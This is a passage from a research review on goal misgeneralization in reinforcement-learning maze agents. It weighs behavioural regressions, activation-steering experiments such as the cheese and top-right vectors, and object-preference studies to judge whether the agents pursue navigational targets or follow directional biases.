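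The regression predicts whether the agent reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. Every extra step is another chance to stray, so even an agent with a fixed preference for cheese would reach it less often when the path was longer. To check that path length affects the choice itself, members of the team edited mazes by hand and read the probability of the first move towards the cheese. This probability reliably fell when they lengthened the corridor from the decision square to the cheese and kept the straight-line distances the same.

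Those edits are among the best evidence that the cheese is a navigational target for this agent at least some of the time. The mouse, the cheese and the corner stay where they are, and only walls further along the corridor change. A rule such as "step towards the cheese if it is within two squares" would give the same probabilities before and after. The agent's probabilities change, which shows that it takes the route into account.

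### Why straight-line distance is awkward

Suppose the agent has two destinations, the cheese and the corner, each with a fixed value, and discounts each value by the number of steps needed to reach it. Its choice then depends only on path lengths. If cheese behind a wall is two squares away in a straight line but 30 steps away along the corridors, the agent treats it as 30 steps away. If straight-line distance still affects the agent's choice after accounting for path length, the agent isn't simply comparing the routes to two targets.

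Discounting has trouble explaining even the effect of path length. At the training discount of 0.999 per step, 20 extra steps reduce the value of a reward by only

$$1-0.999^{20}\approx 2\text{ per cent}.$$

An agent that discounted future reward at the rate used in training would value cheese 25 steps away almost as much as cheese 5 steps away. The trained agent may discount more steeply, but the training reward doesn't explain why it would.

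Straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is the most useful of the three features, but it is hard to see why cheese should attract the agent less because it is far from a corner the agent would be giving up anyway. Mini and colleagues illustrate the effect with two mazes. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese close to the corner. In the other, it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner, even though this cheese is closer to the mouse's path in a straight line. An agent that applied the same penalty per step in both mazes would not make this pair of choices.

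The two mazes are consistent with the statistics, but they aren't enough to establish the argument on their own, because they also differ in other ways and the team picked them as an illustration. A good follow-up would be to move the same short side branch, with cheese at the end, to different places along the route to the corner and see where the agent stops turning into it.

### What the follow-up withdrew

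The original analysis, which Mini and colleagues published online before their paper, had a fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 squares. The agent seemed more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was greater. The team had expected the opposite and said they were confused by the result. With all four features, predictions were right 83.3 per cent of the time, against 69.1 per cent for always guessing "cheese" in that sample.

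A reader warned the team that the features were correlated with each other, so a regression could split an effect between them almost arbitrarily and might even give a coefficient the wrong sign. In a follow-up post on the agent's behavioural statistics, team member Peli Grietzer (2023) ran the regression with many different combinations of features and checked whether any coefficients changed sign. The fourth feature turned out to be a statistical artefact, and he withdrew it.

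He kept the other three. He was confident about the number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner, partly because of the hand-edited mazes, but he called the evidence for straight-line distance to the cheese weak. Across the mazes with decision squares, that distance and the number of steps have a correlation of 0.886, so either can serve as a proxy for the other. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese from the regression did not reduce its accuracy. Turner, who worked on the post with him, said the main change he would have made to the original article was to make this effect a headline result.

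The paper that followed some months later is less consistent. Its main text again concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, while its appendix is more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps. (One table in the paper also gives the coefficient as positive, where the post has the same number with a minus sign. Since both report that its sign was stable, the plus is presumably a misprint.)

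The networks trained with other regions give only modest support for straight-line distance to the cheese as a feature. In the paper's results for 13 networks, its coefficient is negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the coefficients for the other two features are negative in all 13. An argument against simple targets should therefore rest mainly on the distance between cheese and corner, which has much stronger evidence.

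### One goal, several goals or learned responses

One interpretation is that the 5×5-region agent has a single misgeneralized goal. This goal would have to be more complex than the corner-square agent's "go to the top-right corner", because it must also explain the many times the agent goes to the cheese. Grietzer suggests one that might work, in which the agent receives a reward on each turn that is larger the closer it is to the top right, plus a constant reward for reaching the cheese. Later rewards count for less, and the agent acts as if the level continues after it reaches the cheese. The agent would then have more reason to go to cheese near the corner, because it would keep receiving high rewards on the way. Grietzer doubts that models like this will hold up when tested numerically, but thinks they should be tested fairly.

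A rough calculation supports his scepticism. Let the value per turn be $1/m$ at distance $m$ from the corner, and 1 in the corner itself. A side trip of $k$ squares and back means $2k$ fewer turns in the corner and $2k$ more at about distance $m$, so its price is about

$$2k\left(1-\frac1m\right).$$

The model gives a penalty of 6.4 for four squares at distance 5 and 3.8 for two squares at distance 20. It therefore penalizes the short, distant trip less, whereas the agent in the two mazes made the long trip but not the short one. Discounting would widen the gap, because delaying a distant arrival matters less. The model matches the agent's behavior only if the nearer cheese is almost touching the corner, or if the value rises towards the corner in some other way.

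Turner and his colleagues prefer to describe the agent as having several goals, each active in certain contexts. They take this from *shard theory*, the view that training builds a collection of partial goals, or "shards", each of which influences behaviour most in situations like those where it earned reward. In training, the 5×5-region agent always found cheese a short distance from the corner. Shard theory therefore predicts that cheese will attract the agent more strongly when it is near the mouse and near the corner, and the regression results match this prediction.

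Turner also argues against the common assumption that training selects some goal that earns full reward, leaving only the question of which one. Going to the corner does earn full reward for the corner-square agent, but he points out that "go to the top-right 5×5 squares" doesn't for the 5×5-region agent, because the mouse still has to find the cheese within the region. The region contains nine rooms and at most eight openings between them, so an agent that went to the corner and stayed would find the cheese in the corner itself only about once in 16 levels. In the other levels, it would get the cheese only by passing it on the way.

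This is a strong argument against the corner as the agent's only goal, but it leaves open other single goals that earn full reward in training, such as "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right region, then to the cheese". Neither fits the agent's behaviour in the test mazes. If the first were its goal, the agent would always go to the cheese, but it missed the cheese in 28.6 per cent of the mazes with a decision square. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for these misses, because the agent walks competently past nearby cheese and on to the corner. If the second were its goal, the agent would ignore cheese outside the region, but it reached such cheese in the other 71.4 per cent of those mazes.

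One commenter replied that Turner was attacking a view nobody holds. The commenter argued that if reward came first and the network's built-in tendencies only broke ties, training would almost always produce a network that memorized its training data. That is a fair point about theories of training, but it doesn't change the result for this agent.

The evidence for shard theory is also a little weaker than it first appeared. Before the project began, Turner proposed one behavioural experiment, testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for path length. The original article presented the positive result as a success for shard theory, but the follow-up downgraded the importance of straight-line distance. The other predictions are still well supported, though "more active in situations like training" leaves a lot of freedom to decide afterwards which similarities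 count.

On the third interpretation, the agent has no goals, only learned responses to features of the maze, such as long corridors, dead ends and nearby cheese. The dead end in maze 0 fits this view well, as would an effect of straight-line distance, if that effect is real. Grietzer gives a similar description, in which simple rules influence each move and the context determines how much weight each rule gets. The main difficulty for this view is the hand-edited corridors. To explain them, the responses have to depend on the length of a winding path to the cheese, and responses that do so serve the same function as a target.

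Of the three descriptions, "several context-dependent goals" best predicts the 5×5-region agent's choices. One of its destinations is the cheese. The other is only loosely the corner, because the agent sometimes settles well short of it. The arrows could also show whether the agent's priorities change as it moves. If the arrow at the decision square points to the cheese but one further along the same corridor points back, the agent is following different goals at different squares and may move back and forth between them. Grietzer weakly suspects that this happens systematically. Statistics about decision squares can't test this, because they include only one square per maze.

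A reader of his post thought the network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. The reader expected that a larger network, given enough training, would learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, and predicted that "it seeks the cheese" would then be the simpler and more accurate description. Comparing networks of different sizes on the same decision squares would test this prediction.

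### Mirrored, rotated and looped mazes

A search found no tests of either maze agent in mirrored, rotated or looped mazes. Two later projects changed the mazes but trained new agents on them, so their results don't show how the original agents would behave in altered mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) put the training cheese in the top-left corner and built its mazes by placing blocks at random. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, which must contain loops, but its agents chose between objects that differed in colour and shape.

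Mirroring the mazes would add little for agents whose vector fields have been published. The mirror image of a Procgen maze is another maze that the generator could have produced, except that the mouse starts at the bottom right, and the vector fields already include that square. Nobody has published vector fields for the corner-square agent, and this start would test it particularly well. The mouse would be directly below the top-right corner and unable to go any further right. In many mazes it would have to go a long way left before it could come back to the corner. An agent that moved right at every opportunity would struggle with that detour almost immediately.

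Mazes with loops would test whether an agent takes route length into account. In a maze without loops, an agent could do well just by recognizing and avoiding dead ends. Opening a single wall creates a loop and can give the mouse two routes to the corner, one of 20 steps, say, and one of 40. An agent steering for the corner by the shortest route should take the shorter one, even if it begins by going left, and should switch when the experimenter moves the opening so that the other route becomes shorter. An agent that has only learned to avoid dead ends would have no reason to switch, because neither route is a dead end.

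## Evidence from inside the maze network

The evidence presented so far comes from the maze agents' moves. Researchers can also read the numbers the network computes between image and action, change a few of them, and see which moves change. Almost all of this work used the 5×5-region agent.

If the maze agent has a navigational target, its network should contain a signal for the target's location. Changing that signal should make the agent follow a whole route to the new location, even if the route first leads away from it. If the agent has only a directional bias, the network should contain signals for actions such as "up", and strengthening the "up" signal should make the agent go up more often wherever it is.

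An "up" signal doesn't establish a bias, because even an agent that steers perfectly towards a target must have converted its route into "up" or "right" by the last layer. To distinguish a bias from target-seeking, we need to check whether the signal turns on in response to an open square above the mouse or a route that begins by going up.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image and then over the results of earlier filters. Each filter produces a *channel*, a grid of numbers called *activations* that roughly lines up with the squares of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations lie where the cheese is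 and move when it moves.

A network can encode a location without steering the agent towards it, as the critic did with the end wall in CoinRun. To test whether the 11 channels affect the agent's moves, the team replaced those channels' activations with activations from a second maze, left the other 117 channels unchanged and ran the rest of the network. If the channels affect moves only by encoding the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should leave the agent's moves unchanged, however different the walls are, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often change them.

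The team tested this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. Substituting activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The first figure was unlikely to be close to 100 per cent, because the new cheese location often lies in the same direction as the old one, and in some mazes the agent was going to the corner anyway. The 11 per cent figure suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese.

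In 30 mazes, the team found a weaker result when they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square, not just the decision square.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered only when the cheese-tracking channels were replaced, as expected. But replacing these channels had more effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese was in the same place, which wouldn't happen if they carried only its location. Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. The differences are small because most squares in a maze are in corridors with one sensible way to go, so even a complete reversal at one junction barely changes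 the average. The result at the decision squares is more informative for distinguishing a bias from a target.

The team also removed most of the cheese's influence on the agent. They ran the network on a maze with and without its cheese, with the mouse at the start, and called the difference in activations the *cheese vector*. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while the probability of turning towards the corner rose. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so general damage to the network can't explain the result.

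### Steering with one activation

If channel 55 encodes the cheese's location for the rest of the network, a false signal there should attract the agent to a place with no cheese. Researchers set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square, and the agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit specifies only a position, and moving it elsewhere in the grid sends the agent down different corridors. This is hard to explain if the agent has only a directional bias.

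The artificial signal of +5.5 is much stronger than the natural one, which is around 0.6 where the cheese is. The researchers chose +5.5 by trying different values on one maze. The experiment therefore shows that a strong location signal can redirect the agent, but it's less clear how much the channel affects the agent's behavior at its normal strength. Setting the whole channel to zero reduced the agent's pursuit of cheese reliably but only slightly, presumably because other channels carry the same information.

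To measure how well these edits work, Mini and colleagues defined the *normalized path probability*. Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t$ be the squares on the only direct path from the start to the chosen square, and let $a_i$ be the action that leads from $s_i$ to the next one. Then

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

Each score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along a path, so longer paths don't score lower just because of their length. The team removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and averaged the scores. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels with a weaker signal of +1.0 in each.

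Neither figure is a success rate. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the agent makes the correct move with probability 0.99 at 19 of them but only 0.01 at the junction where it has to leave the route to the corner. Its score is

$$(0.99^{19}\times 0.01)^{1/20}\approx 0.79,$$

which is higher than both averages, even though the agent takes the necessary turn only once in 100 tries. The measure gives a junction no more weight than a corridor square. A tester who wants to distinguish a target from a bias should report the probabilities at the junctions separately.

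The two averages are also hard to judge because Mini and colleagues don't give the same average for the unedited agent. They map its scores, which are high near the route from the start to the top-right corner and lower elsewhere. Squares on that route score high even without an edit, so they account for part of the 0.647. The best available comparison is a plot of the edited agent's score divided by the unedited agent's, over 100 mazes. The ratio is above 1 at every distance from the route and peaks at about 5 for squares near it. So the edits do attract the agent, even to distant squares, but it isn't possible to say how much of the overall average they account for.

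### Why distant places are hard to reach

The edited agent's average score is about 0.9 for squares on the route to the corner. It falls below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from the route and stays around 0.2 out to 50 steps. To reach a square off the route, the agent has to leave the route and keep going, although at every step it tends to turn around and head for the upper right. The further the square is from the route, the more steps the agent has to take against this tendency.

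Real cheese has the same limitation, since the agent often ignores cheese that is far from the corner. Replacing activations also worked best near the corner. The agent went to the cheese location from the source maze when that location was near the corner, but usually went to the upper right when it was far away. An artificial signal seems to compete with the agent's tendency to go to the corner, as real cheese does, and to fail in the same places. Moving the real cheese to a square still attracts the agent there better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese that the team didn't find.

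A directional bias could be part of the competing tendency. A member of the team guessed that, in the largest mazes, edits would succeed about 50 per cent of the time for the top-left corner and 14 per cent for the bottom-right. The two tasks are reflections of each other across the maze's diagonal, so an agent with no preference between "up" and "right" should do equally well at both. If the guess is roughly right, this agent prefers going up. The estimate was off the cuff, but measuring both rates would take little effort with the existing code.

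### Belief or motivation

A commenter on the original write-up by Mini and colleagues questioned their description of channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", suggesting that the channel might simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief but could leave the agent's desire to reach it unchanged.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a place, which depends on where the cheese is if there is any. Changing where the agent perceives the cheese to be is therefore one way of changing its motivation. He added that any motivation must ultimately be made of simple operations that don't look like motivation, so the question of whether a channel merely encodes the cheese's location will arise for every part of the network. Grietzer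 defended the label on the grounds that several channels encode the cheese's location but seem to encourage the agent to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze.

The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but expected that editing beliefs would be a poor way to control a more capable agent, because nobody could reliably predict what such an agent would do with a given false belief if it made complicated plans. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts of a network that allow more dependable control. Turner agreed that this kind of editing was unlikely to be practical for controlling very advanced systems, and said he was mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured.

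"Belief" seems the better word for what channel 55 carries. Convolutional filters pass information only a short distance at each layer, so the activations at this stage depend mostly on the nearby part of the image. They can record that there is cheese at a certain spot, but can't yet reflect all the walls between it and a distant mouse. The cheese vector also fits this view. Subtracting it often has exactly the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, and this also works in other mazes if their cheese is within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector has almost no effect, perhaps because the network has already detected the cheese.

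The choice of word makes little difference to whether the agent has a navigational target. This agent's moves depend on its information about where the cheese is, and they change along whole corridors. An agent with only a directional bias might also register the cheese's location, but its moves wouldn't depend on it.

### The top-right vector

None of the cheese experiments shows why the agent goes to the upper right when it isn't pursuing cheese. The main internal evidence on this is Grietzer's observation that the agent is more strongly attracted to the upper right when the highest, rightmost square it can reach is closer to the grid's top-right corner. Opening a corridor to that corner therefore makes the agent more likely to go there. Adding an isolated open square in the corner doesn't have this effect, because the agent can't reach it.

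The two mazes differ only in distant walls, so the observation is evidence against a conditional bias. It also fits an open-ended target better than a fixed place. The distance between the maze's corner and the edge of the grid would matter to an agent trying to get as far up and right as possible, but it shouldn't matter to one whose target is "the corner of this maze".

In a follow-up post, Turner used the observation to compute a *top-right vector*. He took a maze, made a copy with a corridor to the absolute top-right corner, and ran the network on both with the mouse at the start. The vector is the copy's activations minus the original's, at the same layer as the cheese vector. When he added it at each step in maze 0, where the agent normally settles in a dead end on the right, the agent went to the corner instead. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector raised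 the probability of turning towards the corner at the decision square. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

Moving the vector between mazes gave mixed results. The vector from maze 0 sent the agent to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28, it produced what Turner describes as a tendency to go up and then right, and the agent didn't quite reach the corner. A directional bias would look like this, which suggests that the vector contains some signals for actions as well as, or instead of, a signal for a place.

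A vector from the small maze 1 had a different effect in the much larger maze 60, where it attracted the agent to the centre. A location signal explains this more easily than signals for "up" and "right", which should have driven the agent past the centre towards the upper right. If the padding surrounds a small maze on all sides, the maze's top-right corner is near the middle of the image, and the vector would mark that spot in the larger maze too. However, these are single mazes that Turner chose to show, and results from a few hundred pairs would be much better evidence.

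Subtracting the top-right vector does almost nothing, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why. One possible explanation, based on a reader's suggestion, is that the vector makes the network respond as if there were a path all the way to the corner, rather than strengthening the agent's preference for the corner. The original maze has no such path, so subtracting the vector removes a signal that is already absent. Many of the network's later steps also replace negative numbers with zero, so pushing an absent signal below zero may change nothing. The cheese vector would then show the opposite pattern, because adding it to a maze with cheese supplies a signal that is already present. An experimenter could test this explanation by subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that does have a path to the corner, where it should weaken the agent's attraction to the corner.

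### Channels for "up" and "right"

A later project on the same network looked for signals closer to the output by comparing activations in two mazes that differ in a single wall. To get the cheese, the mouse has to go up in the first maze and right in the second. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second.

In mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, as in training, a total above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. The channel was much less reliable when the cheese was elsewhere. With the mouse at the decision square and a total above 30, the agent still went up about 95 per cent of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese. (Decision squares in the training-like mazes also tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner, which the comparison doesn't correct for.)

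The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the agent rarely needs to go up. The agent found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent with the channel unchanged. Channel 121 therefore does make the agent go up, which hindered it in these mazes.

The channel's activity depends on the route, although it resembles the directional bias that the maze agents were supposed to lack. Changing one wall cut its total activity from 36.7 to 1.9, and the author found that when channels of this kind stopped tracking the path to the cheese, they often tracked the path to the top-right corner. Channel 73, which does the same for "right", is the clearest example. Among test mazes where it was highly active at the decision square, the path to the right led to the cheese in 33 per cent and to the corner in the other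 67 per cent. A plain preference for "right" should also show up at squares where going right leads into a blind alley or back to the start. The author doesn't report whether the sample left out such squares, so measuring both channels there would be a useful next step. If channel 121 is as active when "up" leads into a deep blind alley as when it leads to the corner, it is a directional bias.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered another game-playing network that uses direction signals to plan. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The network has channels that each stand for a direction, and high activity at a location means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. Together, these activations store a sequence of future moves. They found that when part of the plan runs into an obstacle,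 negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another route emerge. The Sokoban network has memory and the maze agent doesn't, so the maze agent may work differently. But the example shows that a channel for "up" can be part of a route to a target.

An agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game, may identify its target before working out which way to move. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes this agent, which collects coloured keys in a fixed order on the way to a gem. The study used simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to read facts from the activations in each layer. In the third convolutional layer, a probe could identify the agent's current target 99.3 per cent of the time and its direction of movement 63.6 per cent of the time. Two layers before the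 output, accuracy was 76.8 per cent for the target and 67.3 per cent for the direction. This is roughly what one would expect if the network computed the target first, although the rise in accuracy for the direction is small.

The Heist study also redirected its agent by setting activations to zero in the parts of a cross-shaped maze it was meant to avoid. The walls stayed the same, but the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so this edit is less artificial than setting one to +5.5. However, the network used the same channels, at different strengths, for different objects. Failing to find an equivalent of the cheese channel in another agent would therefore be weak evidence that it has no target.

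### What the internal evidence adds

The internal evidence mostly supports the behavioural evidence that the cheese is a navigational target. Lengthening a corridor by hand changed the agent's choice at the decision square, which is more direct evidence of such a target than a channel that marks the cheese's location. Edits inside the network also show that a location signal is enough to redirect the agent, even when there is no cheese in the maze.

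When the team removed the cheese's influence, the agent still went to the upper right, so that tendency must come from something else in the network. The cheese-tracking channels are therefore not evidence that the agent has the corner as a target. Turner found that the cheese vector worked much as before in nearly all the other networks in the series, although the result for the 2×2 region was ambiguous. In the corner-square agent, it had nothing to remove, because the cheese doesn't affect that agent's decisions.

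To test the corner in the same way, a researcher would need to find channels that track the position of the furthest reachable square, then replace their activations with those from another maze. If the corner-square agent then took the corridors to the false corner, even those that first led left or down, it would have a target there. The top-right vector suggests that such channels may exist in the 5×5-region agent, but nobody has published a search for them in either network.

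## Other documented cases under the same tests

The CoinRun and corner-maze agents are hard to interpret because their reward was always in the same direction. Researchers have also trained agents to reach randomly placed objects, which an agent can't reliably reach by always heading in one direction. The main alternative to a navigational target is then a simpler rule, in which the agent moves straight towards the object and sidesteps any wall in the way, without using the route. An agent following this rule would do well in open levels but get trapped in deep blind alleys.

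### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each Procgen maze. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its training goal. In the 102 runs where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

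An agent with no preference might be expected to choose each object about half the time, but only if it can see both. The game shrinks its 512×512-pixel image to 64×64 before passing it to the agent. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by another team, found that the shrinking made the line disappear in about half of a sample of 100 levels and the gem in about a fifth.

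Suppose an agent has no preference and goes to whichever object it can see, and that the two disappear independently. It sees both objects in 40 per cent of levels, only the gem in 40 per cent, only the line in 10 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. If it picks at random when it sees both or neither, it reaches the gem first in

$$0.4\times\tfrac12+0.4+0.1\times\tfrac12=65\text{ per cent}$$

of runs. Poor visibility could therefore cause some of the imbalance, but 89 per cent is still well above what it would produce. An agent that ignored red lines completely, and found the gem first half the time when it couldn't see it, would score 90 per cent.

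The exclusion rule also slightly favours the gem. Langosco and colleagues excluded runs where the line lay on the way to the gem, but they don't mention excluding runs where the gem lay on the way to the line. In those runs, an agent heading for the line would have reached the gem first.

These mazes have dead ends, so they could provide good detour tests. In the largest ones, an agent is unlikely to find an object by wandering before the episode ends at 500 moves. In a loop-free maze with 337 open squares, a random walk between two squares $d$ steps apart takes $336d$ moves, averaged over both directions, or 16,800 moves for squares 50 steps apart. But Langosco and colleagues don't report success by maze size or the agent's choices at junctions, and they note that it occasionally got stuck in a corner. Its training line must often have been invisible too, so the agent may have learned some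 way of searching. The follow-up suggests wall-following, which an agent without memory can't do properly in a loop-free maze.

### Small mazes without dead ends

To examine the choice with less compute, the follow-up study used 5×5 mazes without dead ends and redrew the objects so that they were always visible. It trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took an average of 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent acting at random.

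The difference is impressive, but these mazes are weak detour tests. If Procgen builds them from rooms as described earlier, a 5×5 maze has a 3×3 grid of rooms, and each room needs at least two openings to avoid being a dead end. A corner room has only two possible openings, so it needs both. The openings of the four corner rooms therefore form a complete ring around the edge. Only the middle room's four possible openings can vary, and it needs at least two of them, so there are just $6+4+1=11$ possible layouts.

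In every layout, the shortest route between any two squares is at most eight steps. Depending on the layout, between 76 and 94 per cent of pairs of squares have a route on which every step reduces the distance to the target, ignoring walls. An agent using the straight-line rule would therefore do nearly as well as one that planned routes, and it would never reach a dead end. The average of 4 steps shows that the agents use the objects' positions, but it is weak evidence about whether they can plan a way around walls.

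An agent without memory can also patrol the ring, going right along the top, down the right-hand side, left along the bottom and up the left-hand side, with one fixed action for each square. If both objects are on the ring, this patrol reaches one of them in an average of 16/3 (about 5.3) steps without using their positions. In an experiment in the study's appendix, some agents still took only 38 steps on average when the team made both objects invisible. The researchers ask what algorithm these agents could be using. One candidate is a patrol that times out whenever both objects are in the middle.

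Patrolling can't explain the results with visible objects, because if just one run in a hundred timed out at 500 steps, it would add 5 steps to the average. A patrolling agent also wouldn't prefer one object to another, but most of the agents did. When the team paired a yellow line with an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible object in about 20 per cent of runs, so the team treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

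Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem. This seems to be because the network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will go to a green line, while one that used the red channel won't. The channel an agent relied on varied with the random seed. With plain black backgrounds, agents' preferences between green and red lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line.

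"Prefers colour to shape" oversimplifies what these agents learned. Many of them seem to head for something bright in a particular colour channel. They could still be targeting an object, since an agent needs some feature to identify the object by.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues also adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

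The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, detouring for keys it could never use. Under Turner's criterion, such detours are evidence that keys affect the agent's choices. A directional bias explains them poorly, because it wouldn't make the agent turn aside for a key. However, Langosco and colleagues don't report how often the agent made these detours, how long they were, or how often it visited the same squares when no key was there.

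The top-right corner of the image shows icons of the keys the agent is carrying. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons while chests remained unopened. No route in the maze leads to an icon, so an agent that only headed for keys it could reach would ignore them.

The simplest explanation is that the network detects keys by their appearance and steers towards them wherever they are in the image. The agent would then be both targeting keys and responding to a visual feature, but it would be wrong about which parts of the image belong to the maze. It probably had little practice with a full display during training, because there was usually a chest to open with a key.

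A habit of drifting to the top right could look the same as seeking the icons, since that is where the icons are. An experimenter could move the icons to the bottom left and see whether the agent follows them, then remove them and see whether it goes back to the chests. Nobody has published either test, or a test of whether the agent takes the corridor that leads to a distant key when another corridor points more directly at it.

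### Preferences between pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied object preferences on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single goal object, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. Each agent and object started at a random place in an 8×8 maze. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to pursue. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first.

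Brown and Young asked whether a single score per object could summarize an agent's choices. They used Elo scores, which were designed for ranking chess players. The difference between two objects' scores gives the odds that the agent will choose one over the other. If an agent chooses crosses over rings by 3 to 1, and rings over diamonds by 3 to 1, its scores predict that it will choose crosses over diamonds by 9 to 1. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

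This figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points, such as 54 to 46. It also covers nearly 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It is still strong evidence that the preferences are stable. An agent that went to the nearest object, or wandered until it hit one, would not consistently prefer crosses. Neither would an agent with a directional bias, which also fails a moved-start test because the random starting positions put the agent on every side of the objects.

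Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history. Their model gives each object a value that depends on its features. Training on a goal $g$ raises the value of $g$ towards a fixed level, $1/\tau$, and changes the value of any other object $o$ according to its similarity to $g$. If all values start at zero and the agent trains on one goal, the result is

$$V(o)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{K(o,g)}{K(g,g)},$$

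where $K(o,g)$ adds up the fitted similarities between each feature of $o$ and each feature of $g$.

Take an agent trained on a red cross. The fitted similarity of "cross" to itself is 8.88, that of "red" to itself is 4.52, and the similarity between "red" and "cross" is −0.41. This gives

$$K(\text{red cross},\text{red cross})=8.88+4.52-2\times0.41\approx12.57.$$

The same sum is 7.87 for a blue cross, or 63 per cent of the training goal's value, and 3.10 for a red ring, or 25 per cent. With the fitted value of $\tau$, 0.698, the agent should choose the blue cross about 1.7 times as often as the red ring. Each object shares one feature with the training goal, but the cross shape adds more value than the red colour.

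The model used 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents and predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear-cut pairs. This fell to 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young recalculated the preferences without the runs that reached neither object. They tested the model on the same agents they had fitted it to, but its average error rose by only about 1 per cent when they held out a quarter of the training histories. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28 per cent instead of 87.71, so the first goal still affected the agents after they had trained on a second.

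These results help show how the target and feature readings can both be right. Learned features determine which object attracts the agent and how strongly, while the object's position determines where the agent goes. Describing the behaviour as "a response to crosses" therefore explains why the cross is the agent's target.

Whether the agents follow routes remains uncertain. Each square of an 8×8 maze is a wall with probability 0.2, and Brown and Young discarded mazes with unreachable squares. Before those discards, the probability that an open square away from the edge has walls on exactly three sides is $4\times0.2^3\times0.8$, or about 2.6 per cent. Deep blind alleys must be rare, so the straight-line rule would usually succeed. Brown and Young didn't score the agents' choices at junctions or measure how far an agent will walk past a less attractive object to reach a better one.

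The finding that shape usually mattered more than colour seems to conflict with the yellow-gem result. Image size may explain part of the difference. Each object in Brown and Young's mazes fills a 16×16-pixel square, whereas an object in a large Procgen maze can shrink to between one and four pixels, too few to show much of a shape. But many agents also followed colour in the small 5×5 mazes, where the shapes were clearly visible, so the network design or the choice of objects probably matters too. Brown and Young trained only one agent with each training history. Since a new random seed can reverse an agent's preference in the small mazes, their averages over many agents are more reliable than their result for any single agent.

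### The minimax-regret experiments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested whether a better choice of training levels could prevent misgeneralization. Its three grid worlds each pair the intended goal with a proxy:

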